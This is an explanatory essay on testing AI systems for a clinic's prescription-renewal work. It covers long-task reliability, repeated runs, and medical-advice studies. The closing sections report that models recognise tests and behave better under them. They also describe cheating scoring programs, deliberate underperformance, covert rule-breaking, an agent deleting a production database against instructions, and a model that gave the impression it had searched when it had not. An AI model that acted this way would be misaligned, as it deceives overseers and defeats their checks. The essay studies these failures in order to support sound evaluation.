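A failed test case isn't always a good reason to refuse certification. The panel might have marked a correct answer wrong, or the case might never come up in the system's work. One mistake in 250 cases is acceptable if the permitted failure rate is 2% and the mistake does little harm. Refusing certification can also leave patients with worse care or none. The certifier has to decide before the test which failures would rule the system out, because it is easy to find excuses for a failure afterwards.

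The asymmetry also affects which cases the certifier should choose. Only a random sample of the clinic's requests can support a figure like 1.2%. A set of the 250 hardest records is much more likely to expose a serious flaw, but a perfect score on it gives no estimate of the overall failure rate. A certifier with enough money should run both tests, starting with the hard cases, because a system that fails those may not need the larger test.

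## Experiments on performance over long tasks

The rule of three treats each renewal request as one trial, but a request can involve many steps. For the patient who takes eleven medicines from three prescribers, the renewal system has to open each prescriber's list, match the drugs, compare the doses, find the kidney result and use all of this in one decision. A system that does each step correctly in a separate test may still fail when it has to do them all in one job. Several research groups have measured how success changes as the job gets longer.

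### Compounding

If a system gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes H steps with probability rᴴ. When r is 99%, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 30 steps 74% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. To complete 30 steps 95% of the time, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured compounding on 105 tasks. In these tasks, an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many turns) sets up and repairs software by typing commands. Most of the tasks have six segments, which the agent receives one at a time. Each segment includes at least one step where the usual method goes wrong, and the agent can discover this only by running commands and reading the output. Later segments build on the results of earlier ones,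 and a run stops at the first segment the agent fails.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most successful of six models, passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash, the least successful, passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. The formula gives almost the same completion rates, since 0.88⁶ is 46% and 0.74⁶ is 16%, but it would do so even if the failure rate varied between segments, because the averages are geometric means of the measured rates. The gap between the models is more informative, because a difference of 14 percentage points per segment became a threefold difference in completion over six segments. A certifier who tested only single segments could easily underestimate the effect of that gap on longer tasks.

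The length of a task is also easy to misjudge. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work, the number of operations, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence. Turns must happen in sequence when the agent can't choose its next command until it has read the last output. Checking eleven medicines against one interaction table involves a lot of work but little depth. Noticing that a dose changed, looking up who changed it and then searching that prescriber's letters for the reason involves more depth.

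The researchers told two models how many turns they had and took a task's depth to be the smallest limit under which either model could pass. In four automatically generated datasets, 94% of the solved tasks needed no more than three turns. On tasks that people had written or reviewed, other models did worse as depth increased, even after the researchers allowed for the amount of work. A test full of long records could therefore still be shallow, and a good score on it would be weak evidence that a model can handle cases where each finding determines what to look for next.

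### Half-lives

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete. It gives them software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to complete a task of that length.

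Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, as in radioactive decay. If that half-life is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

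S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

T is also the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If a model's 50% horizon is T, the half-life model gives its horizon at any other success rate p as T × ln p / ln 0.5, which is 32% of T for 80% success and about 1.4% of T for 99%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. On the half-life model, Opus 4.6 would therefore complete tasks of about 3 hours 52 minutes with 80% success, tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% success, and tasks of about one minute with 99.9% success.

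Ord drew these curves over the results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fit roughly as well as METR's curves, which have an extra parameter. The curves fit human results less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so with a constant hazard they would have completed fewer than 1% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

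### Does the hazard change during a task?

Whether the hazard rises or falls during a long job affects how a clinic should supervise it. If the hazard rises, a reviewer should check the later steps most closely, and the clinic might split the job between fresh sessions. If it falls, failures come disproportionately early, and an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is more reliable for the rest of the job.

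Ord changed his mind about this in February 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that analysts had begun to fit a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), to the data. Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

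For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard implies more failures on short tasks than a constant one. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The middle row uses the type of curve METR fits. Its 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures in 20,000 two-minute tasks |
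|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 38 |
| METR's type of curve | 3 h | 7 min | 55 |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds | About 400 |

These numbers show that two systems with the same 50% horizon could differ tenfold in how often they fail on short, routine work. They don't predict how systems would perform in a clinic, because METR's tasks aren't prescription renewals.

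Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, however precisely METR measures them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 70% at one hour would imply 49% at two hours and 34% at three. The hazard therefore seems to fall, but only because most of the long tasks that the agent completes are easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that a rising hazard can produce the same curve.

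Running each task twice can separate these explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds in both runs of a one-hour task 81% of the time if the task is easy and 25% of the time if it is hard, for an average of 53%. This equals its success rate on two-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, doing one hour's work twice is as risky as doing two hours' work once. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than a fresh first hour, so the task with the same success rate would be shorter than two hours; if the hazard fell, it would be longer.

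Zhao applied this test to two sets of individual run results that METR published. In the older set, five models had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. For the median model among them, the matching task was only about 1.3 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. All five results were statistically significant, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer set, nine of ten such models had a significant result in the same direction, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated times. The main analyses found no significantly falling hazard in either set, but this doesn't prove that the hazard never falls.

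The test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Repeated runs of a task must be independent, because a shared technical fault would make their results agree, which would look like a rising hazard. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. An eight-hour task must also behave like a four-hour task that continues for another four hours. If eight-hour tasks are harder from the first minute, the results could look the same without any change during a task. Researchers would need to test the same tasks at several lengths to settle this. Zhao also says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and coding, which is a good reason for an independent check.

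For a certifier, the differences between tasks may matter more than whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A 50% success rate can therefore come mostly from tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it never completes. If the clinic can tell which requests the agent would never complete, it can send them to a doctor.

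### Repeated edits to one document

A clinic might also ask an AI system to maintain one document for months, such as a patient's medication list. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests this kind of work with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each document comes with related but irrelevant files, as it would in an office.

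Judging thousands of edits by hand would take too long, so the researchers made models reverse their own work. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a program written for that field scores how closely the result matches the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but reordering the ingredients doesn't lower it. The model starts each interaction in a new session, where it sees the current documents but not its earlier conversation.

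The researchers tested 19 models. The table gives the scores of five of them and the share of runs in which the model lost at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a large loss by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
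| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |

The best three models damaged an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models averaged 50%. Kimi K2.5 was almost level with GPT-5 after two interactions but 16 points ahead after 20, so a certifier who stopped after two would have had no reason to prefer it. If each had continued to lose content at its initial rate, GPT-5 would have finished at 41% and Kimi at 39%. Both did better, but Kimi by a much wider margin.

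The losses were also uneven. Models often preserved a document almost perfectly for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Losses of at least ten points accounted for about 80% of all the damage. GPT-5.4 had a loss that large on the first round trip in 14% of runs. Among runs that had avoided one until interaction 14, the risk works out at about 5% per remaining round trip. This lower figure may not mean that the hazard falls over a run. Zhao's objection applies here too, because the runs that were still intact probably had easier documents. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips often repeated edits that the model had already done.

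Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice, while stronger models mostly altered it. On a medication list, a wrong dose would be much harder to spot than a missing drug.

The effects of document length and irrelevant files grew over time. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90% on documents of 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91% and 60%. Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of four models by up to 8 points, but made less difference at the start. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 59%, more slowly than before but with no sign of levelling off.

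Results also varied greatly by field. The researchers call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. A system's ability to edit code safely is therefore poor evidence that it can safely edit a medication list.

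DELEGATE-52 is harsher than ordinary work. Nobody checks the document between edits, and every round trip involves two large transformations, while a clinic would mostly change one line at a time. A well-designed product could keep the medication list in a database and let the model alter only one entry. When the researchers gave four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, their final scores fell by an average of 6 points. But the researchers describe this harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as basic, and a better one might well raise the scores.

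The models are also no longer the newest. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a final score of 72%, far above the 15% of GPT-4o, a model from 16 months earlier. Current models would probably do better, so 25% isn't a good estimate of how much they would damage. The warning about short tests may well still apply to newer models, because two systems can have the same score on one edit for very different reasons.

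### Why accuracy falls

In DELEGATE-52, only the damaged document carries errors from one interaction to the next. In many other jobs, the system also sees its own earlier answers, which can cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that was easy apart from its length. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

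Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. These mistakes are close to pure lapses in attention, since the model could clearly do the step and had all the information it needed.

The accuracy of individual turns also declined. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes carrying over. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text the model had to process. The more wrong totals they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models learn largely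 by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

Much larger models handled the length almost perfectly, but errors in the record still affected them. These errors did not affect Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models seemed to work out each turn afresh. Thinking also helped models do more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six.

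Self-conditioning may therefore be a minor problem for systems that reason before they answer, although the experiment with incorrect records tested only one family of thinking models. Ignoring earlier answers also works better for a running total than for a medication review, where the system needs to remember what it found in the first prescriber's letters.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) offers some evidence on this trade-off. Models' success fell faster as tasks got longer when they saw only a recent part of the history and a short record of the current state than when they saw everything. Sinha and colleagues found that removing history reduced self-conditioning, so the effect of removing history probably depends on what is removed. If the renewal system summarises a long record and leaves out the new heart drug, it can't act on that information later.

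The rest of Mittal's study warrants more caution. Its nine models include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, and if one early mistake spoils every later answer, accuracy would fall in the same way even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant.

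Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are also wrong by the study's own formula. From an average reliability of 61% per step, Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. The formula gives about 2% for 8 steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero for 100 (0.61¹⁰⁰).

The arrangement of a long text can matter as much as its length. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models the same maths problems in different forms. When they mixed together the sentences of several problems, accuracy fell from about 90% to 55%, although the text still contained everything the models needed. Irrelevant material did the most harm when it resembled the relevant part. Both conditions occur in a medical record that interleaves letters from three prescribers about similar drugs.

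Models also stop following some instructions as a conversation gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, MMMT-IF, a user adds requirements during a conversation, such as a limit on the length of answers, that apply until the end. On average, three models met 81% of the current requirements on the first turn and 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the average by 22 points, so the models were able to follow many of the instructions they had missed.

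MMMT-IF dates from 2024, but a 2026 test called SEQUOR had similar results over 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11% for a single requirement and by more than 38% for several at once. For the renewal system, the obvious precaution is to repeat the protocol before every decision, which is easy but won't help if the protocol has too many rules. In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini could apply only about 37 simple word-replacement rules at once with 95% accuracy. Current models can presumably manage more, and a developer could measure the limit for its own system.

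Some of this decline may be detectable from inside the model while it works. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines three internal signals into a "Fatigue Index". The index rises when the model gives less weight to the original prompt, when its internal state drifts from where the prompt left it, and when its predictions of the next word become unusually certain or uncertain. The paper reports that, in nine models, the index predicted worse task performance with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The index also closely tracked how repetitive the text was.

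"Fatigue" is only an analogy here, because a new session clears whatever built up in the last one. The largest of the nine models had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the index may not work as well on a commercial system. A clinic or company that rents its model usually can't read these internal signals, so the developer would have to monitor them.

### Longer horizons and higher reliability

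Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected the values for recent models downwards by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from about three to four months.

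Compounding helps explain this speed. Sinha and colleagues show that a model that gets each step right with probability r has a 50% chance of completing about ln 0.5 / ln r steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which might barely show up on a short benchmark, therefore multiplies the horizon by about ten.

Horizons at higher reliability should follow the same trend with a delay. If the half-life model is right, an agent's 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At four months per doubling, agents would be able to do at 99% in early 2028 what Claude Opus 4.6 could do at 50% in February 2026. Under this model, a certifier who takes a 50% horizon of 12 hours as the length of job that a system can do reliably would overestimate that length by a factor of about 70.

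The delay could also be much longer than two years, because it depends on the shape of the curve at high success rates. With the Weibull curve in the table, the 50% horizon is about ten doublings longer than the 99% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences between tasks of the same length changed even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR's newer set has 228 tasks of all lengths, which is too few to directly measure a 99% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at one length takes about 300 tasks of that length without a failure. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and involve no other agents, while a prescription renewal may depend on a patient's reply or a pharmacist's question. A clinic that wants 99% reliability on complete medication reviews would therefore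 have to test the system on about 300 of them, using its own kind of records, and check the steps as well as the answers.

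## Experiments comparing test conditions with working conditions

Even a clinic that tests a system on 300 complete medication reviews will probably give it each case once, in the examiner's wording, with every tool working and every relevant fact on file. At work, patients phrase the same request in different ways, the laboratory server times out, and people forget to mention things. Researchers have varied these conditions and measured how much the results change. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and that difference is harder to remove.

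### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton researchers used two benchmarks. In GAIA, an agent answers questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer, changing bookings and issuing refunds under written rules. Most developers report only the share of tasks solved, but Rabanser and colleagues assessed four properties drawn from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

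Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is:

(2p − 1)²

Suppose an airline agent handles one refund request correctly in three runs out of five. Then p is 0.6, 2p − 1 is 0.2, and the score is 0.04. Four successes give 0.36. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, because its runs sometimes agree by chance.

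The score isn't very informative for a system that is nearly always right, because at 98% accuracy the score can't fall below about 0.92 in the long run. But it still matters a lot to the renewal clinic whether the same requests fail every time. If every request has the same 2% chance of going wrong on each run, the clinic can run each one twice and send any disagreement to a doctor, and only about eight of the 20,000 will be wrong both times. If the same 400 requests go wrong on every run, the second run catches none of them. A certifier who runs each test case only once can't tell which situation the clinic is in.

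Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low across all the models and had improved very little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but took them in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to say what the system normally does.

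Where they could, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. Results still varied, partly because the number of other requests a server is processing can cause tiny differences in rounding. A system can therefore answer the same request differently at noon and at four in the morning.

A model's measured consistency also depends on the tasks. The METR runs that Zhao discussed mostly agreed with one another and would score at least 0.83 on this formula, perhaps because most of METR's tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. A certifier should therefore measure consistency on the cases the system will handle.

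### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. If the renewal system gets 90% of requests right in the examiner's wording and 81% in patients' own wording, its robustness is 0.9.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the way people type, with abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage. An agent that misreads a question on the open web can start the wrong search and continue with it. A routine statin renewal resembles the airline task, while working out from three prescribers' letters why a dose changed is more like GAIA.

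The researchers also changed date formats, renamed database fields and made tools fail. Nearly all the models handled this well, and, surprisingly, technical faults affected their performance less than rephrased questions did. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the test was milder than that figure suggests. In their published code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment ran as that code describes, a failure reached the agent in only about 2% of calls. A morning with no laboratory results would be a much harder test, and the researchers accept that they covered only a small part of what can change in real use.

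### Knowing when it is wrong, and keeping to the rules

Predictability is whether a model can tell when it has probably failed. After each task, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. Calibration is whether the ratings match actual accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

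Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination is more useful than calibration for supervision. A renewal system that reports 98% confidence in every answer, and is right 98% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor find the 400 wrong ones.

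Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do. Rule compliance is the closest of their measures to attentiveness, because it can count a skipped check even when nothing goes wrong. In their example, an agent changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity, because the caller volunteered a booking number. Newer models broke the rules much less often on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

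Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The evidence is fairly narrow. The τ-bench results come from only 26 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. GAIA uses the live web, which can change between runs. The researchers tried only one harness for each benchmark, and another could have given different results. They used an older model, GPT-4o, to judge which rules the agents had broken. Several newer models have appeared since May 2026.

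Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They also argue that their measures could have given early warning of past failures, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's production database against instructions. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made with hindsight. They recommend requiring minimum scores before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements the less a human checks its work.

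### When people supply the facts

Medical tests usually give the model a complete description of the case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a member of the public has to supply that description. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible answer might mention.

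The Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each person read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

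The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

The results for choosing a course of action, which probably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, were less dramatic. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models, so the models neither helped nor did detectable harm on this measure.

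The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's opening message left out important facts, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. The second loss came when people chose an answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The model that did worst alone did best in conversation, although the differences in the last column are within the margins of error.

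In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This sensitivity to rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues also measured, could be fatal in such a case.

### Which tests predicted the results with people?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on that topic. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

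They then replaced the people with a language model acting as the patient, as many simulated clinics do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more than real people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people's choice of action was only two to three points better, with wide margins of error. Simulated and real results for naming conditions were unrelated. The simulations used GPT-4o with simple instructions, and a more careful simulator might do better. But a certifier who relies on simulated patients should first show that their results predict those of real patients.

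The experiment also has limits. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are several generations old. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it in more detail or in less. The renewal system would probably lose less information this way, since it reads most of the facts from the patient's record. It would still depend on the patient to mention a drug bought abroad or a medicine they had stopped taking.

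### Newer models with incomplete information

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. Within days, researchers tested it on written cases, each in a new conversation, for the study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case described family or friends playing down the symptoms.

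According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product, which is designed for follow-up questions rather than a single response to a written case. The criticism is reasonable, and the test also concentrated on extreme cases that may be rare among real users. But the product still needs a realistic test, because the criticism doesn't show that it would pass one. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA quoted by Advisory Board, wants a controlled trial before companies release tools that make such decisions.

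Hua and colleagues tested follow-up questions directly, using three models available in July 2026. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague or misleading message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which could mean a life-threatening complication.

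Without special instructions, the three models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 first replies, before the patient had answered any questions. None of them asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines at that stage. The models were more careful when the first message already sounded dangerous. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three opened with emergency warning signs and questions.

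A short instruction to ask first and advise afterwards reduced the 9 out of 12 to none. It also led the models to write a summary for a clinician in 10 of 12 conversations, compared with none before. So part of the problem is how developers set up the system, which they can fix with little effort. But the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right question, since only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

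These are small demonstrations. Each of the 12 results in a condition comes from one run of one case on one model, and results vary enough between runs that a repeat could look different. No real patients took part, and early advice isn't always harmful, since the replies usually included warnings. The study shows that the behaviour persists in newer models, but doesn't measure how many patients it would hurt.

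Unlike the participants in the Oxford study, novices who used language models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without them. But on many of the benchmarks, those with models scored lower than the models did alone, possibly because they relied on the models too little or in the wrong places. So even when a model clearly helps people, its score alone can be a poor guide to what they will achieve with it.

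### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a problem for examiners if the model then behaves differently. Suppose the renewal system recognises 400 of 500 test cases as tests and checks the kidney result in all 400. It takes the other 100 to be real and skips the check in ten of them. If the examiners count each skipped check as a failure, it scores 490 out of 500. At the same 10% rate in the clinic, where every request is real, it would skip the check about 2,000 times a year.

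A system's ability to recognise a test affects some kinds of test more than others. If the system can't read a scanned letter, knowing that it is being tested won't help. But that knowledge could make it use the abilities it does have more carefully, so tests of attentiveness are more vulnerable than tests of competence. A model could also do worse on purpose, which would make a test for dangerous abilities misleading.

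Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asking which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task. But a model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it while working, or may consider it and act no differently.

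Developers look at what models write in their reasoning during tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated examiner. This figure excludes any cases where the model recognised the test without writing so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in a short preliminary test. However, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's behaviour without much more work.

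Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to make them more aware of the test, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

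These tests use artificial situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. They do not show that the training did nothing or that models generally behave badly when nobody is testing them, and they cannot provide an error rate for prescription renewals. They do undermine the rule of three's assumption that the test is representative of working conditions. Even if the test requests have exactly the same mix as the clinic's queue, the test may not be representative if the system can detect that no patient is waiting.

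### Cheating on the test

A model can also earn a high score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

In a made-up example, an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks properly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. The examiner would report a success rate of 70% by counting cheating as success, 50% by counting it as failure, and 62.5% by leaving those 20 tasks out. Each method has a drawback. Counting cheating as success measures the scoring program's weaknesses along with the agent's ability. Counting it as failure may underestimate an agent that could have done the task honestly. Leaving the tasks out assumes the agent would have done about as well on them as on the others.

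For a certificate, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because the clinic needs the work done. If the examiners' program checks only that the system has filled in the field "kidney result reviewed", a system could pass by filling it in every time. To catch this, the examiners would have to check whether the system opened the result. They also need to decide how to count cheating before they see the scores, because the developer will prefer whichever rule gives the highest score.

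### Tests built from real use

If artificial tests are unrealistic and easy to recognise, one remedy is to build tests from real use. A modest version is to collect questions from ordinary people instead of examiners. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), students, faculty and staff asked language models about their own health concerns. Penn State reports that the models were nearly 76% accurate. A clinic can learn more from this result than from an exam score about how models handle everyday questions, although people at a university event aren't typical patients.

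Developers can go further and replay real conversations. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and had a newer model write the next reply. The models were much less likely to remark on being tested in these replays than in purpose-built tests. The method also exposed a fault that nobody had thought to test for, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for the answer.

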